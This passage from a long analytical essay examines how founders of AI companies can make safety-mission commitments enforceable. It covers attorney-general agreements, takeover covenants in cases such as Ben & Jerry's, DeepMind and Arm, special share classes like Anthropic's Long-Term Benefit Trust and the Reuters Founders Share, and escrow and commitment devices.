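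A $5 billion fine written into the agreement may be unenforceable, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment far out of proportion to the likely loss, and nobody can calculate humanity's loss from a skipped safety test. Money may also come too late, since a developer can't take back model weights once it has published them. It would be better for the company to agree in advance that a judge may stop a release while the dispute continues. The PBC should be a party to the agreement, so that the order binds the company that trains the models and any payment comes from its investors instead of the charity.

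Finally, the agreement should state when the time to sue starts and how long it lasts. Delaware allows parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 to set a period of up to 20 years. The period could start only when the company gives the enforcer written notice of the relevant facts, so that the company wouldn't benefit from hiding a breach until the time to sue ran out.

### When the enforcer has an election to win

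Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, who may have goals that compete with enforcement. California's agreement opens with statements about OpenAI's contribution to the state, including thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic impact. Its first term concerns keeping OpenAI's headquarters there. When Attorney General Bonta announced the deal, he listed a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California" alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. A company that can threaten to move jobs elsewhere can use that threat to seek leniency. Delaware has a similar conflict because it earns a great deal from companies that choose to incorporate there.

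Political ambition can also lead to too much enforcement. In 2002 a charitable trust that controlled Hershey, the chocolate maker, planned to sell the company. Local people feared for jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that his intervention cost the trust about $850 million. He was supposed to protect the trust's beneficiaries, but most of them were children from poor families, who were less able than Hershey's workers to reward him with votes.

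An enforcer may also settle for less than the beneficiaries want. In New York, a hospital misused part of a $10 million gift for treating alcoholism, and the state's attorney general settled with it on terms the donor's widow found too weak. In 2001 an appeals court let her sue on behalf of her husband's estate, and without that ruling the settlement would have ended the dispute.

With OpenAI, too much enforcement seems a smaller danger so far than too little. Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the 2025 terms, and California's November 2026 lawsuit relies on general state law instead. Among the other available enforcers, investors may profit from a breach, a rival such as Musk may profit from suing, and a small nonprofit may run out of money.

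Founders can make it harder for any one enforcer to privately give up its right to enforce an agreement by asking a judge to turn the agreement into a court order. If the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California were a court order, they could weaken it only with the judge's approval, ideally after a public hearing, and a breach could be contempt of court. The agreement has no such protection, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it with a signature.

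## Mission-protection agreements in company takeovers

The buyer of a company will appoint its directors and control its budget, but may have no interest in the founders' promises. Founders can ask the buyer to take on those promises as a condition of the sale. They have the most leverage just before they sign, and very little after the buyer has paid.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must usually seek the best price for stockholders, so they may struggle to justify a lower bid with better mission terms. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) reports the first ruling on whether this duty applies to directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs). The judge held that it doesn't. A PBC's board can therefore accept a lower price for a stronger promise to protect the mission, but this only helps if the promise survives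 the sale.

### What a seller can ask for

The main contract in a takeover is the merger agreement, and the promises in it are called covenants. Most covenants cover the period between signing and closing. A seller that wants protection after closing has to add longer-lasting covenants, such as a promise to keep a factory open for five years.

The seller can also ask for an independent board inside the acquired company, whose members the buyer can't choose or dismiss. The buyer might need that board's consent for certain decisions, which at an AI developer could include releasing a model or changing the safety framework. In some countries, the buyer can give undertakings to a regulator, which can then enforce them itself.

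Covenants are hard to enforce after a takeover closes. At closing, the seller's shareholders exchange their shares for cash, and the company they sold becomes a subsidiary of the buyer. The buyer then owns the party to which it made the promise, and a parent company is unlikely to let its subsidiary sue it. The former shareholders have been paid in full and would find it hard to show a loss, even if the contract let them sue. Unless the agreement gives someone else the right to enforce it, the detection probability, q, is close to zero, because nobody can act on a breach, even one that everyone can see. The buyer may also control both parties that must sign any amendment to the contract.

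### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its political campaigns, tried to solve this problem when the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement is public because co-founder Ben Cohen attached it to a court filing, the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

Seven of the eleven board seats went to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever chose one director and could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing, or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found that the step would damage the brand's essential integrity.

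Unilever kept control of finance, operations and anything else the agreement didn't give to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, after consultation, and had the final say on the annual business plan. This division left room for dispute over who could decide to stop selling ice cream somewhere, because that decision is both a moral stand and an operational choice.

Unilever promised not to make large job cuts for two years or move the business out of Vermont for five. Ben & Jerry's would give at least $1.1 million a year to charity for ten years, and continue after that unless the work of its charitable foundation stopped being "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". The board's powers had no end date. Unilever's chief counsel at the time said of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock", according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to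 Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

Under the agreement, two named directors, acting together, could enforce the promises about employee benefits, jobs, Vermont and a fund for socially minded suppliers. This was narrower than the account in Food Online (2000), which reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. Individual directors could sue over the appointment or removal of board members. Only the parties to the agreement could enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand, and after the merger the only party with a reason to sue was a Unilever subsidiary.

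For about twenty years this hardly mattered. According to the foundation's memorandum, the board stopped a Vermont factory from closing and resisted cheaper ingredients, and the foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. The memorandum is one side's case, but in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), co-founder Jerry Greenfield also credited the merger agreement with protecting the brand's freedom to speak out for more than two decades.

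The trouble began when the mission started to cost the parent company money. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Investors and American politicians protested, and in 2022 Unilever sold the brand's rights in Israel and the West Bank to a local company. The independent directors sued Unilever that July and settled in December. The ice cream stayed on sale throughout the area, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. A judge in a separate lawsuit by a pension fund found that Unilever had ultimate control over whether to carry out the boycott, BusinessWorld reported.

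In the settlement, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority. It also promised $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair and at least $20 million over ten years to a company that supports Palestinian farmers. In November 2024 the directors sued again. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, threatened to dismantle the board, and later removed the chief executive for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied the censorship allegations and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

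In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum. According to the foundation, Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's unusual governance would not change. Within days of the spin-off, Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for the brand's directors, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. It then declared the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible and told two other directors to leave by the end of the year. The plaintiffs argued that this amounted to removing the directors, but BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the defendants called it a lawful application of governance rules. Magnum also accused Mittal of abusive conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

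Most of the claims failed because of the gap in the enforcement clause. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, ruling that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf. He acknowledged that the board's authority and its limited power to sue were "in tension" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The two claims that survived in full concerned missed payments under the settlement (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). The directors could also challenge the new eligibility rules. So the promises that survived best were about money and board seats, where the contracts made it easier to tell who had lost something.

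Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen said Magnum had added the directors improperly. By 1 December the foundation was planning to close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding, an account Magnum disputes. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) also reported that the brand's sales had grown 9% so far in 2026, which suggests that customers had not punished Magnum much.

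Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers asked whether the structure protecting Ben & Jerry's mission was ever built to last. Much of it could easily have been made stronger in 2000, when Unilever wanted the deal. The agreement could have let the independent directors enforce every power it gave them and required Unilever to pay their lawyers. It could also have counted any new rule that disqualifies a sitting director as removal. An AI developer negotiating a sale could ask for both terms.

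### DeepMind and Google

In 2013, the London AI company DeepMind needed money and computing power. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spent much of the year negotiating a sale that would let the company operate separately from its new owner. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in The Economist's 1843 magazine.

When Google bought DeepMind, it promised to set up an ethics board. The two companies had also reportedly signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile, the ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The account of the contract came from one unnamed person familiar with the deal, and neither company has published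 the text, so outsiders can't tell who could enforce it or whether it is still in force.

DeepMind later spent years asking for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The Verge Today pointed to DeepMind's losses, which reached £477 million in 2019, as one reason Google could not afford to let it go. The same report said the ethics board's membership and scope had never been clear. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and Hassabis became head of the combined unit.

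DeepMind had little to bargain with after the sale, because Google paid for its staff and computers. Its researchers could threaten to quit, but they would have had to leave their work behind. In 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise that Google would never use their technology for weapons or surveillance. In February 2025, Google removed its own public pledge against such uses, in an announcement co-written by Demis Hassabis, one of those founders. A founder who becomes a senior executive of the buyer is a poor choice to enforce the buyer's promises.

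### WhatsApp and Facebook

WhatsApp's founders made their assurances mainly to users. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service in February 2014, co-founder Jan Koum wrote that nothing would change for users. WhatsApp collected little personal data and carried no advertising. Facebook also told the European Commission, which was reviewing the merger, that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically.

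In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the advertising use. The European Commission found that matching WhatsApp and Facebook accounts had already been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information.

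The fine was about half a percent of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, and it left the merger approval in place. The Commission fined Facebook for what it had told the Commission in 2014, not for breaking its privacy assurances, because those had never been a condition of the deal. If they had been, Facebook would have needed permission to depart from them. Data protection regulators still had powers over the data sharing, and their pressure led Facebook to suspend it for advertising in Europe.

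The founders did have one enforceable right. If Facebook began "implementing monetization initiatives" without their consent, they would immediately receive the shares they were still owed. The other co-founder, Brian Acton, told Forbes in 2018 that he had tried to use this clause when he left. Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring such initiatives, and Acton gave up about $850 million. Even if he had won the shares, Facebook could still have sold advertising. Facebook, now called Meta, began showing advertisements in part of WhatsApp in 2025.

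### Cadbury, Arm and the Takeover Panel

Britain has gone further than most countries in holding bidders to what they say, largely because of the American food company Kraft's takeover of the chocolate maker Cadbury. Cadbury had planned to close its Somerdale factory near Bristol and move production to Poland. In September 2009, during its pursuit of Cadbury, Kraft said it believed it could keep Somerdale open. It won control in early February 2010 and announced a week later that the factory would close.

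The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, concluded that Kraft had honestly believed its statement but had no reasonable basis for it, because Kraft didn't know how far Cadbury's move had progressed. The Panel publicly criticized Kraft in May 2010 but did not fine the company or reopen the factory. In March, Kraft had promised a parliamentary committee that it would close no more British factories for two years, and it appears to have kept that more specific promise.

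The Panel tightened its rules in 2011, so that bidders had to disclose their plans for staff and sites and would normally have to stand by those statements for a year. It changed them again in 2015, after the drug company Pfizer made five-year promises in its failed bid for AstraZeneca but reserved the right to break them if circumstances changed significantly. Bidders must now choose between two kinds of statement:

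- A post-offer intention statement describes what the bidder plans to do. It must be honest and reasonable when the bidder makes it, but the bidder can later change its mind if it has good reason.
- A post-offer undertaking is a binding promise for a stated period. Its terms must be specific and open to objective assessment, and can't depend on the bidder's own judgment. The bidder has to report on its progress, and the Panel can require an independent supervisor and ask a court to enforce the promise.

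The Japanese investment company SoftBank gave undertakings of this kind when it bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in 2016. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double Arm's British workforce within five years. The Panel monitored SoftBank's compliance, and Arm appears to have met the workforce target by the deadline in September 2021. Six months later, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its global staff, mostly in Britain and the United States.

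An AI developer's mission is harder to check than Arm's staff count. A promise to "develop AI for the benefit of humanity" would fail the Panel's test because it depends on the developer's judgment. A promise to give outside evaluators 30 days with every new model before release would probably pass. But the Panel mainly covers public companies, so it would not have protected DeepMind, a private company, and it has no power over takeovers of American developers.

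### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Who could enforce the main promise | How measurable it was | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Directors for board seats; for the mission, a company the buyer owned | High for seats and payments, low for the mission | No end date for the board | About two decades of independence, then a new board; part of the lawsuit continues |
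| DeepMind | Unknown, because the contract is secret | Low | Reportedly until AGI and beyond | Autonomy talks failed in 2021 |
| WhatsApp | Founders for their own shares; regulators for misleading statements and data use | Moderate | None stated | Data sharing in 2016, a €110 million fine in 2017 |
| Cadbury | Takeover Panel | High | None stated | Closure announced within a week; public criticism |
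| Arm | Takeover Panel, through the courts if necessary | High | Five years | Apparently met, with job cuts soon afterwards |

Arm is the only case with an exact promise, a deadline and an enforcer the buyer didn't control, and it is also the clearest success. That fits the theory, but SoftBank had already said it wanted to expand Arm, so it might have hired as many people without the undertaking. The Cadbury promise was just as easy to check and still failed, which suggests that being easy to check does little for a promise without a binding duty to keep it.

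These cases show how buyers get out of mission agreements. Magnum changed who could be a director, and Facebook argued about what "implementing" meant. A drafter can guard against these moves without knowing how common they are. The cases can't show how often mission agreements fail, since they are famous largely because something went wrong or politicians took an interest. A buyer that keeps a promise to a small company for ten years gets no headlines, and most private merger agreements never become public.

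Ben & Jerry's also suggests that such agreements can still have value after the sellers have left. Two decades of partial independence may be worth a great deal to an ice cream company. But a promise that holds only until it becomes expensive would be less reassuring for an AI developer, because the decisions that matter most, such as delaying a powerful model, are likely to be the most expensive.

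### Hiring the staff without buying the company

A large company can now get most of what it wants from an AI startup without a takeover. It hires the founders and leading researchers and pays for a license to the technology. Because it doesn't buy the startup's shares, contract terms that depend on a merger or a change of control may never apply.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees without acquiring the company. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to Inflection's models. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, so its directors had to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, including the company's stated public benefit. That duty stayed with the remaining company, which turned to selling AI services to businesses, and Microsoft did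 not take it on.

Britain's competition regulator decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger under its rules, then cleared it. So regulators can treat a deal as a merger even when it isn't structured as one, but this regulator's job was to assess harm to competition, not to protect Inflection's mission.

In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Google took no stake in the company, and its license was not exclusive. Investors' contracts often treat an exclusive license of a company's main technology as a sale, but may not mention a nonexclusive one. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days.

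Merely offering jobs to a company's staff can also defeat its control structure. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go, and Altman was back as chief executive within days. The nonprofit's legal rights had not changed, but it risked controlling a company with almost no staff.

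Founders could make the mission protections apply more widely, such as whenever one company hires more than, say, a quarter of the research staff within a year and also licenses the startup's models. The startup would then need its independent directors' consent to grant the license. Those directors could also control any waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $30 million for such a waiver. The license could require the licensee to run the startup's safety tests on any model built from the licensed technology, and let the independent directors cancel the license if it doesn't.

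None of this would stop the researchers from leaving. Courts in California, where many AI developers are based, refuse to enforce almost all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A buyer that wants only the researchers' expertise can hire them one at a time and do without the license.

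## Special shares and trusts that guard a mission

Ben & Jerry's had to bargain over its mission because Unilever was buying all its shares. Founders who sell only part of a company can separate votes from ownership. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on profits. A company can issue a special share that pays nothing but lets its holder appoint directors or veto certain changes. It can give that share to a trust, a foundation or the founders.

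### What a special share can block

| Power | Example | What the holder can do | What the power doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's nonprofit | Replace directors who neglect the mission | A particular release, unless the directors object to it |
| Majority of stockholder votes | Anthropic's co-founders | Block a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation, and elect the remaining directors | Decisions that belong to the board, such as changes to the safety framework |
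| Veto over listed changes | The news agency Reuters | Block a takeover or a change to a protected rule | Anything not on the list |

Delaware law also gives a special share some protection. A class of stock votes separately on any amendment to the certificate of incorporation that would harm its special rights, so whoever holds the only share in a class can veto such an amendment.

A merger can get around this veto. In *Warner Communications v Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court denied preferred stockholders a separate vote on a merger that replaced their shares, because their certificate didn't clearly extend their veto to mergers. In *Elliott v Avatex* (1998), the state's supreme court allowed a separate vote because that company's certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Founders who create a special share should include those words in its terms.

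### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
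| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the Class T stock by amending its certificate of incorporation after a funding round. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four made their career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust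 looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says one of those four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own. The trustees don't manage the company or set its strategy. If they dislike a decision, their main remedy is to replace the directors who allowed it.

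That remedy depends on the trust keeping its seats full. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. For about five months, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Stockholders had chosen the other three, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could normally break a tie.

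The co-founders' Class F share lets them decide the other three board seats and most other stockholder votes. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it, and the co-founders keep its votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Four of the seven co-founders must agree on how to cast it. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the co-founders are deadlocked over a board candidate whom 60% of Class A votes support, the candidate also gets 60% of the Class F votes and wins.

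The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it and this lasts for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could control 50.1% of the general vote. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the co-founders can also name ranked successors confidentially. The public may therefore not know who is next in line.

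### Who can amend or dissolve the trust

The certificate that loops examined, which predates the stock offering, required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. An even earlier version also required 75% of the board to approve changes to its provisions on the trust, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

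But stockholders may not have to amend the certificate. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic as writing that stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent "if sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders agree". In principle, they could use this power to install cooperative trustees, who would then give any consent the certificate requires.

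The trust's designers intended this as a failsafe against trustees who misuse their power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required supermajority grows over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. Some failsafe is reasonable. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that Ben & Jerry's directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them.

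Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's registration statement that the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This is consistent with Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which reported a month earlier that employees' special shares would serve as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's ability to check the co-founders depends on the employees.

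Neither Anthropic's phrase about supermajorities nor the designers' account includes a percentage, and the percentage matters a great deal. Suppose the threshold is s percent of the general vote and the Class F share counts toward it. The co-founders would then need this fraction of the Class A votes:

(s − 50.1) / 49.9

If the Class F share counts in a vote to dissolve the trust, the co-founders would need about a third of the Class A votes, including their own, to meet a two-thirds threshold, and about 70% to meet an 85% threshold. Outside investors could not meet either threshold without the co-founders. If the Class F share doesn't count, outside investors might be able to dissolve the trust over the co-founders' objections.

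These details depend on a trust agreement and a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in early October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed four days before the filing. The table separates what Anthropic has made public from what those agreements could change.

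| Question | Publicly known | Depends on the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | The trust elects four; the general vote elects three | Whether the trust has promised to choose certain people |
| Who chooses the trustees? | The existing trustees, by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms | Any further rules on who is eligible |
| Who can change or dissolve the trust? | Large enough supermajorities of stockholders, without the trustees' consent | The percentages, and which shares count |
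| Who can enforce the trust's terms? | Anthropic, and stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough | How much stock, and for how long |

The people Anthropic's mission is meant to benefit can't sue the trustees for neglecting it.

### OpenAI's Class N shares

OpenAI's nonprofit gets its power over the operating company's board from its Class N shares, but Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no votes. The nonprofit also has a financial stake in the company it oversees, unlike Anthropic's trustees.

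OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it chooses the operating company's whole board, and its safety committee can halt a release directly. But it is less independent in practice. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the operating company's board, so they would largely be dismissing themselves if they removed it. Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from its directors.

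The nonprofit can also agree to reduce its own special voting rights, and California's attorney general can't veto the change.

### What happened to the Reuters share

Reuters has one of the longest records of any company with a veto share. In 1941 its newspaper owners adopted principles to protect its independence. The first was that no single interest, group or faction should ever control it. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a company run by trustees. The trustees could use this share to outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control, and a separate rule limited any one shareholder to 15%.

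The share's hardest test came in 2007, when Thomson, a Canadian information company, offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family would own about 53% of the combined business, which plainly conflicted with the first principle, but the trustees approved the deal. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that Reuters's future came before the principles, which would mean nothing if the company was too weak to survive. In return, the family agreed to vote with the trustees on anything the trustees considered a threat to the principles.

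The Founders Share still exists more than forty years after Reuters created it, and the trustees used it to win real concessions. But it didn't prevent the outcome that the first principle ruled out. If an AI developer were losing to a rival, its trustees could face the same argument, that they must relax a safety rule now or there will be no company left to pursue the mission.

Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than others, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Some of the difference may arise because founders tend to leave successful companies to foundations. Long survival also doesn't show that a company kept its mission, and low manager turnover could mean patience or weak supervision.

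A foundation can use its votes when it wants to. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but owns about 28% of the company's capital. In October 2025, after a dispute with the foundation, the company's chair and other independent directors agreed to leave. But the foundation wanted a faster commercial recovery, so its control made the company more responsive to competition.

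### A hostile majority of investors

Anthropic's structure protects best against outside investors. Class A holders have 49.9% of the general vote, so even if they all voted to replace the board, they couldn't elect a single director against the co-founders' wishes. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no general vote. Once the Class F share lapses, investors could elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so investors couldn't replace all their directors at once.

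OpenAI's investors have even less say in choosing directors, because the nonprofit appoints them all. But investors and business partners can apply pressure without voting. Microsoft's job offers to OpenAI's staff, for example, helped return Sam Altman to his post in 2023. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and some of the suppliers that own its stock also help finance it. After Google bought $10 billion of stock at the time of the offering, Anthropic could still ask it for another $10 billion, subject to conditions. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to influence safety decisions.

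### Trustees who agree with management

Neither company's structure does much to protect its mission if the guardians stop objecting. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms, so a majority that trusts management can keep appointing people who share its view. Before appointing a trustee, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. This lets a senior executive comment on the people who are supposed to check her company, though it doesn't give her a veto.

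Trustees may approve a decision because it is right or because they have been captured, and outsiders can't tell which. Publishing the trustees' reasons for important decisions would help, as would letting an outside scientific body appoint some trustees. Limiting trustees to a single six-year term would also free them from worrying about reappointment.

### Founders who change their minds

Suppose five of Anthropic's seven co-founders decide that a safety rule is costing the company too much. They can't use the Class F share to rewrite the rule, because that is the board's job. If the trust's directors refuse to change it, then on Mowshowitz's reading the co-founders would next try to persuade the employees to help them overrule the trust.

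This would be a real obstacle if many employees joined for the mission. But owning stock may give them a financial reason to vote the other way, and management controls hiring, so it can gradually change who votes. The co-founders might also never need a vote, because two of them run the company day to day and could persuade the directors that circumstances have changed.

### Should founders hold the deciding vote?

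The argument for founder control is that without special votes, Anthropic's co-founders would soon have to answer to investors who may not care about safety. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. In its filing, Anthropic described the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". When Amodei announced the release pause eleven days after the company went public, outside stockholders had no vote that could reverse it.

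The co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth from the company, which should weaken their financial motive to cut corners. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Keeping a fifth would leave each with about $4 billion, so they would still lose money if the share price fell.

The founders' own beliefs may be a greater danger than money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). Founders who believe this can weaken a safeguard in good faith because they think the mission requires them to stay at the frontier. The Class F share gives them more power to act on that belief, and outsiders have no vote in which to object.

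Founder control made most sense while the trust was new and had few directors on the board. Now that the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, Anthropic could make the arrangement more credible by letting the trustees veto any attempt by the co-founders and employees to weaken the trust. Stockholders could keep a failsafe against trustees who abuse their position, but it should require a court to find misconduct first, so that stockholders couldn't use it just because the trustees had refused a profitable release.

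## Escrow, forfeitable deposits and irrevocable grants

Trustees can give way under pressure, as the Reuters trustees did in 2007. Founders can depend less on other people's resolve by handing over money, shares or legal rights before the pressure starts. The simplest way is escrow, in which the developer gives an asset to an independent agent, such as a bank. The agent must return the asset if the developer keeps its promise and transfer it to someone else if the developer breaks it.

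| Device | What the developer gives up | Who decides, and on what evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Cash or shares | The agent, on a certificate from a named evaluator | The parties to the agreement jointly tell the agent to return the asset |
| Surety bond | A yearly premium, and a promise to repay the insurer | The insurer pays when the beneficiary shows a breach | The bond is too small, or the insurer can't pay |
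| Agreed damages | Nothing in advance, but a contract fixes the sum | A court, on proof of breach | The court rejects the sum as a penalty, or the other party waives it |
| Irrevocable trust | Ownership of money or shares | The trustees, on whatever evidence the trust's terms require | The trustees side with the founders, or a court changes the terms |
| Irrevocable license | The right to stop others using a patent, program or model | Nobody has to release anything; a user who is sued shows the license to the court | The license has vague conditions |

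As far as outsiders know, no AI developer has backed a safety pledge with an escrow deposit, a surety bond, agreed damages or an irrevocable trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust isn't irrevocable, because large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change it. Developers do grant irrevocable licenses, but to give models away rather than to restrain themselves. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, which it can't revoke for users who follow the terms. Evidence on how well deposits, bonds, agreed damages and trusts work therefore comes from individuals and other industries.

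### People who stake their own money

Green Bank of Caraga, a small bank in the southern Philippines, took part in two randomized trials. The first, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), offered 710 clients an account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its main attraction. 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, although this came to only about $8 per person.

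Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested forfeitable deposits in a study of 2,000 smokers. A bank offered 781 of them an account in which they could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back. Those who failed or didn't take the test lost it all to charity.

Only 83 smokers (11%) signed up. They deposited about $11 on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and 66% of them failed. The offer still helped. In a surprise test six months after the accounts closed, when nobody had money at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of more than a third.

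A third trial, at another Philippine bank, let clients choose their own penalty for falling behind on weekly deposits. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports that 27% accepted the offer and that 55% of those defaulted, losing between $3.50 and $7. They had overestimated their self-control and chosen penalties too small to change their behavior. Founders are likely to make the same mistake, because they choose the penalty when the promise is still easy to keep.

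In other ways, these trials are a poor guide to companies. Smokers risk their own money to resist a craving, while a chief executive risks the stockholders' money and may have left by the time the company forfeits it. The low take-up matters more than these differences. Before the offer, 74% of the smokers who signed said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. If companies behave similarly, voluntary deposits will mostly attract developers that already intend to keep their word, and reckless ones will decline.

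### Coal mines and oil wells

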